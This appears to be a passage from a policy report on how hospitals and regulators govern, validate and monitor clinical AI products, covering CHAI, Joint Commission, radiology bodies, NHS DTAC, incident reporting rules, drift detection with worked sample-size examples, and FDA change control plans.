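The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released its *Assurance Standards Guide* as a draft in June 2024, then reissued it as the *Responsible AI Guide* with nearly the same text but different terminology. "Quality assurance" became "quality evaluation", "standards" mostly became "guidance" or "best practices", and the principle of "fairness and equity" became "fairness". The six stages and most of the advice stayed the same. The *Responsible AI Guide* still suggests that a certified outside laboratory could confirm an organisation's own review, although CHAI gave up its plan for a network of such laboratories in 2025.

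CHAI puts a checkpoint after planning, after the assessment stage, after the pilot and at regular intervals during general use. The checklists in CHAI's *Responsible AI Guidance* break these reviews into yes/no questions, which teams first answer about their own work. A "yes" does not always mean the result was good. For example, CHAI advises hospitals to determine whether a vendor can document how it tested for bias, and the answer would still be "yes" if the documents showed a large gap between patient groups.

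CHAI's definition of fairness is hard to meet because it includes equal performance across protected groups, and a model usually can't be equal on every measure if a disease is more common in one group. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients. If 100 patients in the first group and 50 in the second have the disease, 47% of the model's flags are correct in the first group but only 30% in the second. A hospital therefore has to decide which measure matters most for each product. The definition also rules out explicitly using protected characteristics such as gender in decisions. Read literally, that would exclude a heart-risk model that takes the patient's sex as an input, even if that input makes its predictions more accurate for women.

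### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits US hospitals, announced a partnership with CHAI on 11 June 2025. Their joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, followed in September. It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance covers billing and scheduling tools as well as clinical ones.

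The guidance's most practical advice is about buying. It says a hospital should ask how the vendor tested the product and checked it for bias, and whether the vendor will validate or tune it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. Before signing the contract, the two sides should also agree on who will monitor the product. These questions will matter more after 28 December 2026, when US developers of certified record software will no longer have to disclose such facts. The guidance does not specify how many patients a hospital should test the product on or what result is good enough.

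CHAI (2026) published eight more detailed "playbooks" on 27 May, on subjects such as AI policy, risk assessment and managing vendors. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification a few days later. It certifies organisations, not products, and applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. CHAI designed the playbooks partly to help organisations earn the certificate.

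In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first to earn this certificate, after the Joint Commission reviewed its governance, privacy safeguards, handling of bias, monitoring, transparency and staff training. The announcement gives no test results for any of the network's AI tools. The certificate is some evidence that the network would notice if its sepsis alert performed badly, but weak evidence that the current alert performs well.

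### What professional bodies expect

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs the most concrete scheme, a recognition programme for imaging sites called ARCH-AI. ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires a site to have a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead. The site must also keep an inventory of its models, have local experts assess each model on local data, document how it trains users, and register for ACR's national imaging registry. The site itself attests that it meets these criteria.

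The college also issued a joint statement in 2024, by Adrian Brady and colleagues, with the Radiological Society of North America and radiology societies from Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. It covers developing, buying, implementing and monitoring AI tools. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists published *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* the same year, along with guidance on software that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted principles on AI in 2023 and later issued an eight-step governance toolkit. The National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct, whose life cycle appears earlier, sets out six commitments for everyone involved in health AI.

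| Body | Who it expects to act | What distinguishes its guidance |
|---|---|---|
| ACR | Imaging departments | Specific local records, including model versions and which scans go to which model |
| Multi-society statement | Developers and radiology departments | One set of advice for both sides of a purchase |
| Royal College of Radiologists | UK imaging and radiotherapy departments | A professional checks every computer-drawn outline before treatment |
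| AMA | Doctors and the leaders of their organisations | Whoever mandates an AI system should bear liability if the mandate stops doctors from reducing the risk |
| National Academy of Medicine | Everyone, from developers to patients | Commitments to equity and to staff well-being as well as performance |

The AMA's position on liability addresses a problem also raised in the Dora workshops, that clinicians could be blamed for a system they had little chance to refuse. But the position is only a professional body's policy, and a court would apply existing law. The AMA also represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them.

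These documents differ in their level of detail more than they conflict. A radiology department that meets the ACR criteria has probably done much of the monitoring that the Academy's code would require, but a hospital could endorse the code without testing anything.

### The NHS purchasing criteria

NHS buyers use a national checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), to assess digital health products of all kinds, and AI scribes have to meet it. The supplier completes a form and attaches evidence, which for an AI product would normally include the maker's DCB0129 safety case and recent security test results. The buyer then decides whether the evidence is good enough. NHS England revises the form from time to time, so the buyer should check which version the supplier used.

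DTAC sets no minimum accuracy, so an image reader with mediocre sensitivity could satisfy it by having secure servers and a well-kept hazard log. A buyer that wants evidence about the model itself has to ask for it separately, for example through NICE's evidence standards or certification to BS 30440. The hospital's own safety case under DCB0160 is also separate.

Buying clinical AI can take a long time even with national support. Angus Ramsay and colleagues studied an NHS England programme to introduce AI for chest imaging at 66 hospital trusts, and reported in 2025 that contracting took 4 to 10 months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts were due, 23 of the trusts were still not using the tools in patient care. Hospital staff had to fit the work around their other duties, and the products had to connect to many different IT systems.

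### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 adult stays a year wants to buy a sepsis alert.

A hospital starts with its inventory because it may already have an AI alert. Electronic record suppliers can add AI features to software the hospital already uses, so it can acquire a tool without anyone there deciding to buy it. The American College of Radiology's inventory records each model's version, deployment date or instructions for use. Recording which wards use the alert and who can switch it off would also help.

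A committee then reviews the proposal. It needs clinicians, IT staff, and people who understand privacy, security and patient safety. The risk tool in CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) helps the committee decide how much scrutiny a product needs by rating its risk as low, medium or high on a series of factors. A sepsis alert rates high on closeness to the patient because clinicians use it in their decisions. It also rates high on training data if the vendor shares nothing about that data.

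On human oversight, the tool gives a product a low risk rating if an expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it. A nurse who checks every sepsis alert seems to meet that condition for false alarms but not for missed cases, because the software gives no alert when it misses a septic patient. The committee should therefore rate false alarms and missed cases separately.

Next comes local validation. The committee should first write down what result would justify going ahead, as IHI's *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends. If 5% of the hospital's 10,000 patients develop sepsis, it has about 500 cases a year. To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, it needs:

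n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246 septic patients

That is about six months of records. Testing for bias takes more records. If 15% of those 246 patients belong to a minority group, the hospital has only 37 cases from that group, and the margin of error for it is about 13 percentage points either way. The hospital could easily miss a real gap of 10 points.

CHAI recommends a silent run on current patients after this test. Stored records can make an alert look faster than it is. For example, a blood result may carry the time the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory released the result an hour later. A silent run would reveal the delay and show how many alerts each ward should expect per shift.

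Staff training comes before the first live alert. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend training each role on the specific product, including its limits. CHAI's advice to small clinics treats this training as essential and general AI education as "nice to have", which also seems the right priority for a hospital with little time. For example, knowing that a sepsis alert misses one septic patient in five is more useful to a nurse than knowing how a neural network works.

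The hospital then pilots the model on a few wards. ACR requires the cybersecurity or compliance team to check a model before it enters routine use, and The ICE Community reports that ACR's newer practice parameter and ARCH-AI both advise sites to define rules for stopping a model. The committee would compare the pilot's results with the criteria it wrote earlier and decide whether to extend the pilot.

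Someone also has to be responsible for the alert. CHAI gives each product a business owner (usually a clinician if the product affects care), a technology owner who maintains it, and an executive sponsor. The Joint Commission guidance calls only for one or more designated people to lead AI across the organisation, so a hospital could follow it with one person nominally in charge of 100 products. CHAI's arrangement is better for a sepsis alert because a ward sister who notices a problem at the weekend needs to know whom to call.

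### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and published the results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

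Newer figures from ONC, the federal health IT office, are higher. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may have differed in how they counted hospitals that tested only some of their models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both also rely on self-reports, and a hospital could report an evaluation whether it had tested 5,000 patients or once compared a few dozen predictions with outcomes.

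Health systems are also more likely to have an AI committee than the records it needs. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of the tools in clinical use. Some of the others may keep a list by hand, which can work for a dozen products. OR Manager (2025) reports a separate 2025 survey by the Healthcare Financial Management Association, in which only 18% of health systems had mature governance and a comprehensive AI strategy.

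Small hospitals use less AI and have more trouble testing it. In ONC's 2024 figures, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Money and staff explain part of the difference, but small hospitals also have too few patients to measure an alert's performance precisely. A hospital with 1,000 adult stays a year would have about 50 septic patients, so its estimate of the alert's sensitivity would have a margin of error of plus or minus 11 percentage points. It would need about five years to collect the 246 cases in the earlier calculation, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then. CHAI adds that community health centres have limited bargaining power with vendors and lose trained staff to turnover. Templates and worksheets can help with policies and contracts, but they don't solve the problem of having too few patients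 for testing.

### The dispute over assurance laboratories

One remedy is for hospitals to share the testing. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues argued that the United States had plenty of guidance on evaluating AI but no public national mechanism for applying it. They proposed a network of laboratories, run as a public-private partnership, that would test models against common standards. CHAI took up the idea and planned about 30 laboratories.

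The case for using an outside laboratory is strong for small hospitals. Twenty hospitals with 50 septic patients each a year could supply 1,000 cases, enough to test the alert precisely and to examine several patient groups. An outside laboratory also has less reason than the vendor to overlook a poor result. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* says that smaller systems would be at a disadvantage if each hospital had to build its own laboratory. It also describes laboratories run by large AI developers as ethically unsatisfactory.

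A test result from pooled data may not hold at a particular hospital. In 2025 the company BeeKeeperAI opened CHAI's first certified testing service, which offered to test heart failure models on patient data from Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, the service could not do local validation for hospitals, and no models were in testing when it opened. The developer would pay for the test and decide whether to publish the result, so hospitals would be more likely to see good results than bad ones.

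The loudest objections were about industry control. CHAI's founders and backers included Mayo Clinic, Duke, Microsoft and Google, some of which develop AI themselves. In 2024 four Republican members of Congress warned the health department that assurance laboratories would lead to "regulatory capture and stifle innovation" (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*). The startup investor a16z argued that CHAI would let large technology companies decide who could enter the market.

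The Trump administration took up this argument in October 2025. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that the previous administration had tried to outsource regulation to companies that profit from it. O'Neill also objected to making startups submit their work to competitors, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

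Part of this criticism was exaggerated. CHAI never had legal power to keep a product off the market, although the op-ed claimed that the Biden administration had given it the power to regulate startups. O'Neill himself stressed that CHAI had no regulatory authority. Two federal officials sat on its board as non-voting members until July 2024, which made the relationship look closer than it should have. The concern about competitors is stronger. If most hospitals refused to buy a product without a laboratory's approval, a voluntary test would work much like a licence, and an academic centre with its own sepsis model would have a reason to judge a rival's model harshly.

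CHAI replied that its 3,000 members include startups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*. This is a weak answer because a large membership does not show who writes the tests. CHAI's certification rules were a better answer because they required testing services to disclose conflicts of interest. BeeKeeperAI's platform was designed to run a company's model on a hospital's data while protecting both, which reduces the risk that a competitor learns how the model works. But Mount Sinai had invested in BeeKeeperAI, so this arrangement also had a conflict of interest to disclose.

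Politics was probably not the main reason the network failed. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* that the idea collapsed around the start of 2025, months before the op-ed. By that account, hospitals wanted help with the products they already had more than they wanted tests before purchase. One wealthy hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI also never publicly settled basic questions, including who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. It turned to recommending companies that sell oversight software, and in February 2026 it told those companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

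The need for shared testing remains, and smaller efforts have continued. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for testing models that predict cardiovascular disease. A health charity that sells no models is a more credible judge than a coalition of developers, though it would still need to publish failures as well as successes. Hospitals would also need a local check, but a small hospital could run a simpler one if a trustworthy laboratory had already tested the same version of the model on thousands of similar patients.

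### Stages covered

| Document | Who does the work | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's guides and checklists | Developers and hospitals | 1 to 4, 6 and 7, with a compliance check for 5 | Pass marks |
| Joint Commission guidance and certification | Hospitals | 6 and 7 | Performance of a particular product |
| ARCH-AI | Imaging departments | 6 and 7, with the purpose of each model from 1 | Outside inspection |
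| Multi-society radiology statement | Developers and radiology departments | 1 to 3, 6 and 7 | A way to check who follows it |
| Royal College of Radiologists' guidance | UK imaging and radiotherapy departments | 6 and 7 | Products outside those departments |
| AMA principles and toolkit | Doctors and their organisations | 1, 6 and 7 | Detailed test methods |
| National Academy of Medicine's code | Everyone involved | 1 to 3, 6 and 7 | Specific tests and records |
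| DTAC | Suppliers and NHS buyers | 6, using the supplier's earlier records | Accuracy and benefit to patients |

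## Monitoring, updates and incident reports

A hospital's checks before purchase show how a product performs when it goes live, but the patients, equipment and software can all change afterwards. Device law requires the manufacturer to collect information about the product in use (post-market surveillance) and to report serious incidents to the regulator.

### What makers must collect and report

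The newest rules are the UK Government's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024), which apply to devices put on the market or into service from 16 June 2025. MHRA's *Summary of main changes introduced with the statutory instrument and associated guidance* (2025) lists a surveillance plan among the new legal requirements. The plan must state how long the maker expects the product to last, how it will collect incidents, complaints and users' experience, and which thresholds would make it reassess the risks. Even class I products need a plan, and Dora was in that class in 2023.

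The maker must also write regular summaries of what it finds. For class III devices and implants, an approved body must review each summary and issue its own report. For a class IIb sepsis alert, the body only has to consider the summary during routine surveillance.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, imposes similar duties and nearly identical deadlines. The US relies more on reports of individual events. Makers must investigate complaints, and FDA can order a surveillance study for some higher-risk devices. However, most makers of 510(k) devices do not have to send FDA a periodic summary.

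| | United States | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic summary | Yearly for devices with premarket approval | At least yearly for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa, "when necessary" for I | Yearly for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa, every three for I |
| Serious public health threat | 5 working days if urgent action is needed | 2 days | 2 days |
| Death or unanticipated serious decline in health | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
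| Other serious incidents | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Rising trend in incidents | No general duty to report | Report if it could change the balance of benefit and risk | Report if it could significantly worsen the risk analysis |
| Hospitals | Report deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days | Encouraged to report; some countries require it | Encouraged to report |

The deadlines run from when the maker or hospital becomes aware of the event. Britain's 15-day limit used to be 30 days, according to MHRA's *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025). US makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

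The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would relax EU rules by giving manufacturers 30 days to report serious incidents that don't involve death, serious deterioration or a public health threat, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The longer deadline would probably apply mostly to near misses, since the legal definition of a serious incident already covers events that might have caused serious harm. Near misses are valuable evidence about AI because an alert that misses a septic patient has the same fault whether or not a nurse catches the case. The proposal would also have makers of class IIb and III devices update their summaries once in the first year and then every two years, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*.

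The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which begin in August 2028 for medical devices, also include monitoring after sale, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Hospitals will have to monitor these systems following the instructions and report serious incidents to the maker, which is a firmer duty than they have under current EU device law.

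Software that is not a medical device, such as an exempt ambient scribe, falls outside all the device rules in the table.

### When a wrong answer is an incident

The British regulations define an incident to include "an erroneous result provided by a diagnostic medical device" that informs a treatment decision. If image-reading software misses a cancer, that can therefore count as an incident even if the software ran as designed. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might lead, to death or serious harm. Including indirect harm is important because diagnostic software usually harms patients through someone's decision.

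US rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A maker that advertises a sensitivity of 90% can therefore argue that any one missed cancer is among the 10% it told users to expect, and so is not a malfunction.

If 100,000 women attend screening and 600 have cancer, software with 90% sensitivity misses 60 of the 600. If sensitivity falls to 85%, it misses 90. Each miss looks like an ordinary error and nobody can tell which 30 are extra, so the problem is visible only in the miss rate.

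Trend reports could catch this kind of decline, but the British rules are stricter for in vitro diagnostics, which test samples such as blood, than for software that reads medical images. Makers of in vitro diagnostics must report a significant increase in expected wrong results compared with the performance stated in the instructions. Makers of image-reading software have only the general trend duty, which lets them judge whether an increase matters enough to report. The stricter duty would suit image-reading software just as well.

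### What incident reports and recalls show

Boris Babic and colleagues examined FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). They found 943 reports for 823 devices, and a handful of products accounted for most of the reports. For comparison, a sepsis alert that misses 20% of septic patients would miss 100 a year at a hospital that treats 500. Ten such hospitals would have 1,000 missed cases in a year, more than the total number of reports for all 823 devices.

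Existing incident reports often contain little information about the AI. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) had too little information to judge.

David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 incident reports from 2015 to 2021, of which 16% involved actual harm. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Another 7% arose from how people used the device, and those were about four times as likely to cause harm. This supports monitoring the input data and how people use the device, as well as the model's accuracy. However, the figures cover only what people chose to report, so they can't be used to estimate how common each problem is.

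In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Branden Lee and colleagues reported 182 recalls among 950 AI devices, affecting 60 of them (6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. A software recall often means a corrected version or a warning to users, and the hospital may keep using the product. A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety because faults that nobody has found don't lead to recalls.

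Clinicians rarely report a wrong output as a device fault, for several reasons. The patient's true diagnosis may emerge months later at another hospital. A radiologist who agreed with the software may regard the miss as a personal error, and may not know which version was running. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* reports that respondents to the UK National Commission's call for evidence described under-reporting and low awareness of the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a problem to the MHRA. MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025) records that the commissioners discussed giving better feedback to people who report incidents. That might help, because staff have little reason to report another incident if they never hear what happened after the last one.

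### Drift and why it is hard to see

Even perfect incident reporting would not reliably detect drift, which appears as a gradual change in the product's error rate. A routine change such as a new scanner can start it. Ardic and Dinc give examples from cardiology, including CT scanners that reconstruct images differently and ECG machines that use different sampling rates or filters.

Andrew Wong and colleagues studied the Epic sepsis model at 24 US hospitals in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%, or about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the extra alerts may have been appropriate, because the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses still had to deal with them. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

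That change was easy to notice because the number of alerts jumped. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to see. Suppose a hospital uses an image reader on 200 patients a week, 10 of whom (5%) have the disease. At 90% sensitivity, the software misses 1 of those 10 cases. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses 2, and one extra missed case a week could easily be chance.

The hospital can calculate how many confirmed cases it needs to tell the difference. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number is approximately:

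n = [1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 69

At 10 cases a week, that takes seven weeks, during which the software misses about seven more patients than it would have before. Less favourable conditions make the wait much longer:

| Conditions | Confirmed cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 69 | 7 weeks |
| The hospital learns only half of the true diagnoses | 69 | 14 weeks |
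| Only 1% of patients have the disease | 69 | 35 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls to 85% instead of 80% | About 250 | 25 weeks |
| The fall affects only a group with 15% of the cases | 69 from that group | 46 weeks |

The second row optimistically assumes that the known diagnoses are a random half. Hospitals usually do follow-up tests on the patients the software flags, and may do none on the others. A hospital that tests only flagged patients will calculate a sensitivity of 100% both before and after the fall, because it never finds the patients the software missed.

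Counting flags would do little to help the hospital detect the fall, because with a specificity of 85%, the software would flag about 37.5 patients a week before it and 36.5 after. The hospital could also check a random sample of unflagged patients, but before the fall it would have to check about 160 to find one missed case.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that runs this test on fresh data every seven weeks has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if the software hasn't changed. Control charts, which factories use to detect production faults, can manage this risk with stricter limits for repeated checks.

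Because confirmed diagnoses come slowly, it makes sense to watch faster signals too, such as missing inputs, the number of alerts and how often clinicians override them. These can prompt an investigation within days, but they don't prove that accuracy has changed. Ardic and Dinc also warn against relying on one headline measure and recommend a small set that includes calibration. A hospital could check calibration by adding up the model's predicted risks each week and comparing the total with the number of cases that occur.

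### Shared registries

Hospitals can detect some problems faster by pooling their results. Twenty hospitals like the one above would together have 200 confirmed cases a week, so they could collect 69 in under three days. Pooling works well for a fault that affects every site, such as a bad update, but poorly for a local problem. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled figure drops only to 89.5%. A registry therefore needs to report each site's results separately as well.

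According to Saini and colleagues, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry supports monitoring after deployment, comparison between sites and review of cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagree. Information about the scanner and the patient can help explain why results differ between sites.

Hospitals can easily measure how often the software disagrees with the radiologist because they already have the radiology reports. But if both miss a cancer, the registry records agreement. Radiologists who see the software's output before writing their reports may also be more likely to agree with it. Linking the registry to later diagnoses would solve much of this problem, though the results would take longer to arrive. Hospitals worried about privacy could run the same analysis on their own records and share only the totals, which Saini and colleagues call federated evaluation.

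On 30 September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered performance measures, data sources, evaluation methods, how people interact with the software, and what should trigger a response when performance declines. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request proposed no new requirements, but it was useful because it sought methods that hospitals and manufacturers had already used. Existing US reporting rules mostly specify what to do after someone notices a problem and provide much less guidance on how to detect one.

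### Predetermined change control plans

If monitoring reveals a decline, the maker may want to retrain the model. Under US law, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for specific future changes when FDA first reviews the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). FDA's 2024 edition sets out the three parts of a plan:

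1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and the performance it must achieve.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass criteria in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

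FDA illustrates this with intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. Suppose the original sensitivity was 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker could release a new version to hospitals without a new application if it causes significantly fewer false alarms and has a sensitivity of 89.5%, with a lower confidence limit of 87.6%. If the lower limit were 86%, the update would fail, because the test would not have ruled out a loss of more than 3 points. Because the maker compares every update with the original version, small losses can't build up as they can along a chain of 510(k) products.

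In FDA's example of a disallowed change, the maker finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The maker needs a new application because its plan contained no method for testing such predictions. Even a planned change can require a new application if the maker departs from the method in its protocol. In FDA's example of this, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard.

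The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device illegal to sell. The main weakness is that FDA does not review each update's test results before release, so a lot depends on the maker testing honestly and keeping good records. FDA recommends telling users about each update and its effect on performance. It also suggests that makers consider whether users can decline an update, how to return to the previous version, and how to track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events, which are one of the largest gaps in incident reporting.

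With a plan, the maker doesn't have to file a new application for an update, but the hospital still needs to know whether the new version works on its own patients. The hospital should keep a set of past cases and run each update on them before or soon after release.

### The same update in Europe and Britain

EU device law has no formal equivalent of the US plan yet. The maker of the intensive-care alarm would normally have to discuss the retrained model with its notified body and might need approval before releasing it. According to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, the Commission's proposal would let the maker and the notified body agree a plan in advance, and the maker could then make specific changes without prior notification. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* suggests that the Commission had adaptive technologies such as AI in mind.

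The MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for change control plans in 2023, but the UK's 2002 regulations have no formal route for such plans either. An approved body would probably need to consider the update to the alarm. If the alarm were class I software, no outside body would check the update before release.

Advertising the ability to predict instability would change the product's intended purpose, so the maker would have to reassess the device under all three systems.

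Because of these differences, hospitals in the US, Germany and the UK could be running different versions of the same product. Incident reports and registries therefore need to record the version, or averaging results across versions could hide a problem with the newest one.

An update that removes a danger to patients can also create separate duties to notify the regulator. In Great Britain, the maker must normally send the MHRA its draft safety notice before it alerts hospitals, unless the fix is urgent. In the United States, the maker generally has 10 working days to report a correction made to reduce a risk to health.

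### Should the maker or the hospital monitor?

One argument for having the maker do the monitoring is that it has legal duties and can fix the product. It can also compare results across all its customers, so it may notice that sensitivity fell everywhere after an update, while each hospital sees only a few extra missed cases. Asking hundreds of hospitals to repeat the same analysis would waste money, and many don't have the staff.

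The case for monitoring by the hospital is that it has the most important information. It knows when it replaced a scanner, how nurses respond to alerts and, at least for some patients, what the final diagnosis was. The MHRA's AI Airlock found that the maker often can't see any of this. The hospital can also switch off an alert the same day it finds a problem.

Makers and hospitals also have reasons not to look too closely for a decline in performance. A maker that finds one may have to warn every customer, and may prefer to blame local conditions. A hospital that finds one may have to review past patients and explain why it didn't act sooner.

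One public body told the UK's National Commission that makers should be responsible for robust design, healthcare providers for safe deployment and governance, and clinicians for clinical judgement. This division is sensible, but it leaves responsibility for monitoring partly unassigned, because a decline in performance can come from the design, the deployment or both.

The maker should probably have the main duty to analyse performance, and the hospital should have a duty to supply the data. For example, a hospital could send monthly counts of flagged, confirmed and missed cases, with the software version and any changes in equipment. The maker would return that hospital's results alongside those of other sites, and an independent registry could check the analysis. The hospital should still set its own rules for switching the product off, because it is responsible for the patients. Saini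 and colleagues similarly recommend agreeing in advance what would lead a hospital to stop the software or return to an earlier version.

The law currently requires little of this from hospitals, so they need to write it into the purchase contract. Even then, a small hospital may struggle to confirm enough diagnoses. Regulators could help by making data sharing a condition of sale for high-risk products, though someone would have to pay for the hospital's work.

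### Stages covered

| Document or scheme | Who does the work | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| British surveillance rules | Maker, with an approved body above class I | 7 | A duty on hospitals to supply data |
| EU surveillance rules | Maker and notified body | 7 | A duty on hospitals to supply data |
| US event reporting rules | Maker and hospital | 7 | Routine measurement of accuracy |
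| FDA's change control guidance | Maker | 5 and 7, with re-testing from 2 and 3 | FDA review of each update's results |
| Assess-AI | Imaging departments and ACR | 7 | Cancers that both the AI and the radiologist miss |
| FDA's 2025 request for comment | Anyone who chose to respond | 7 | Any requirement to act |
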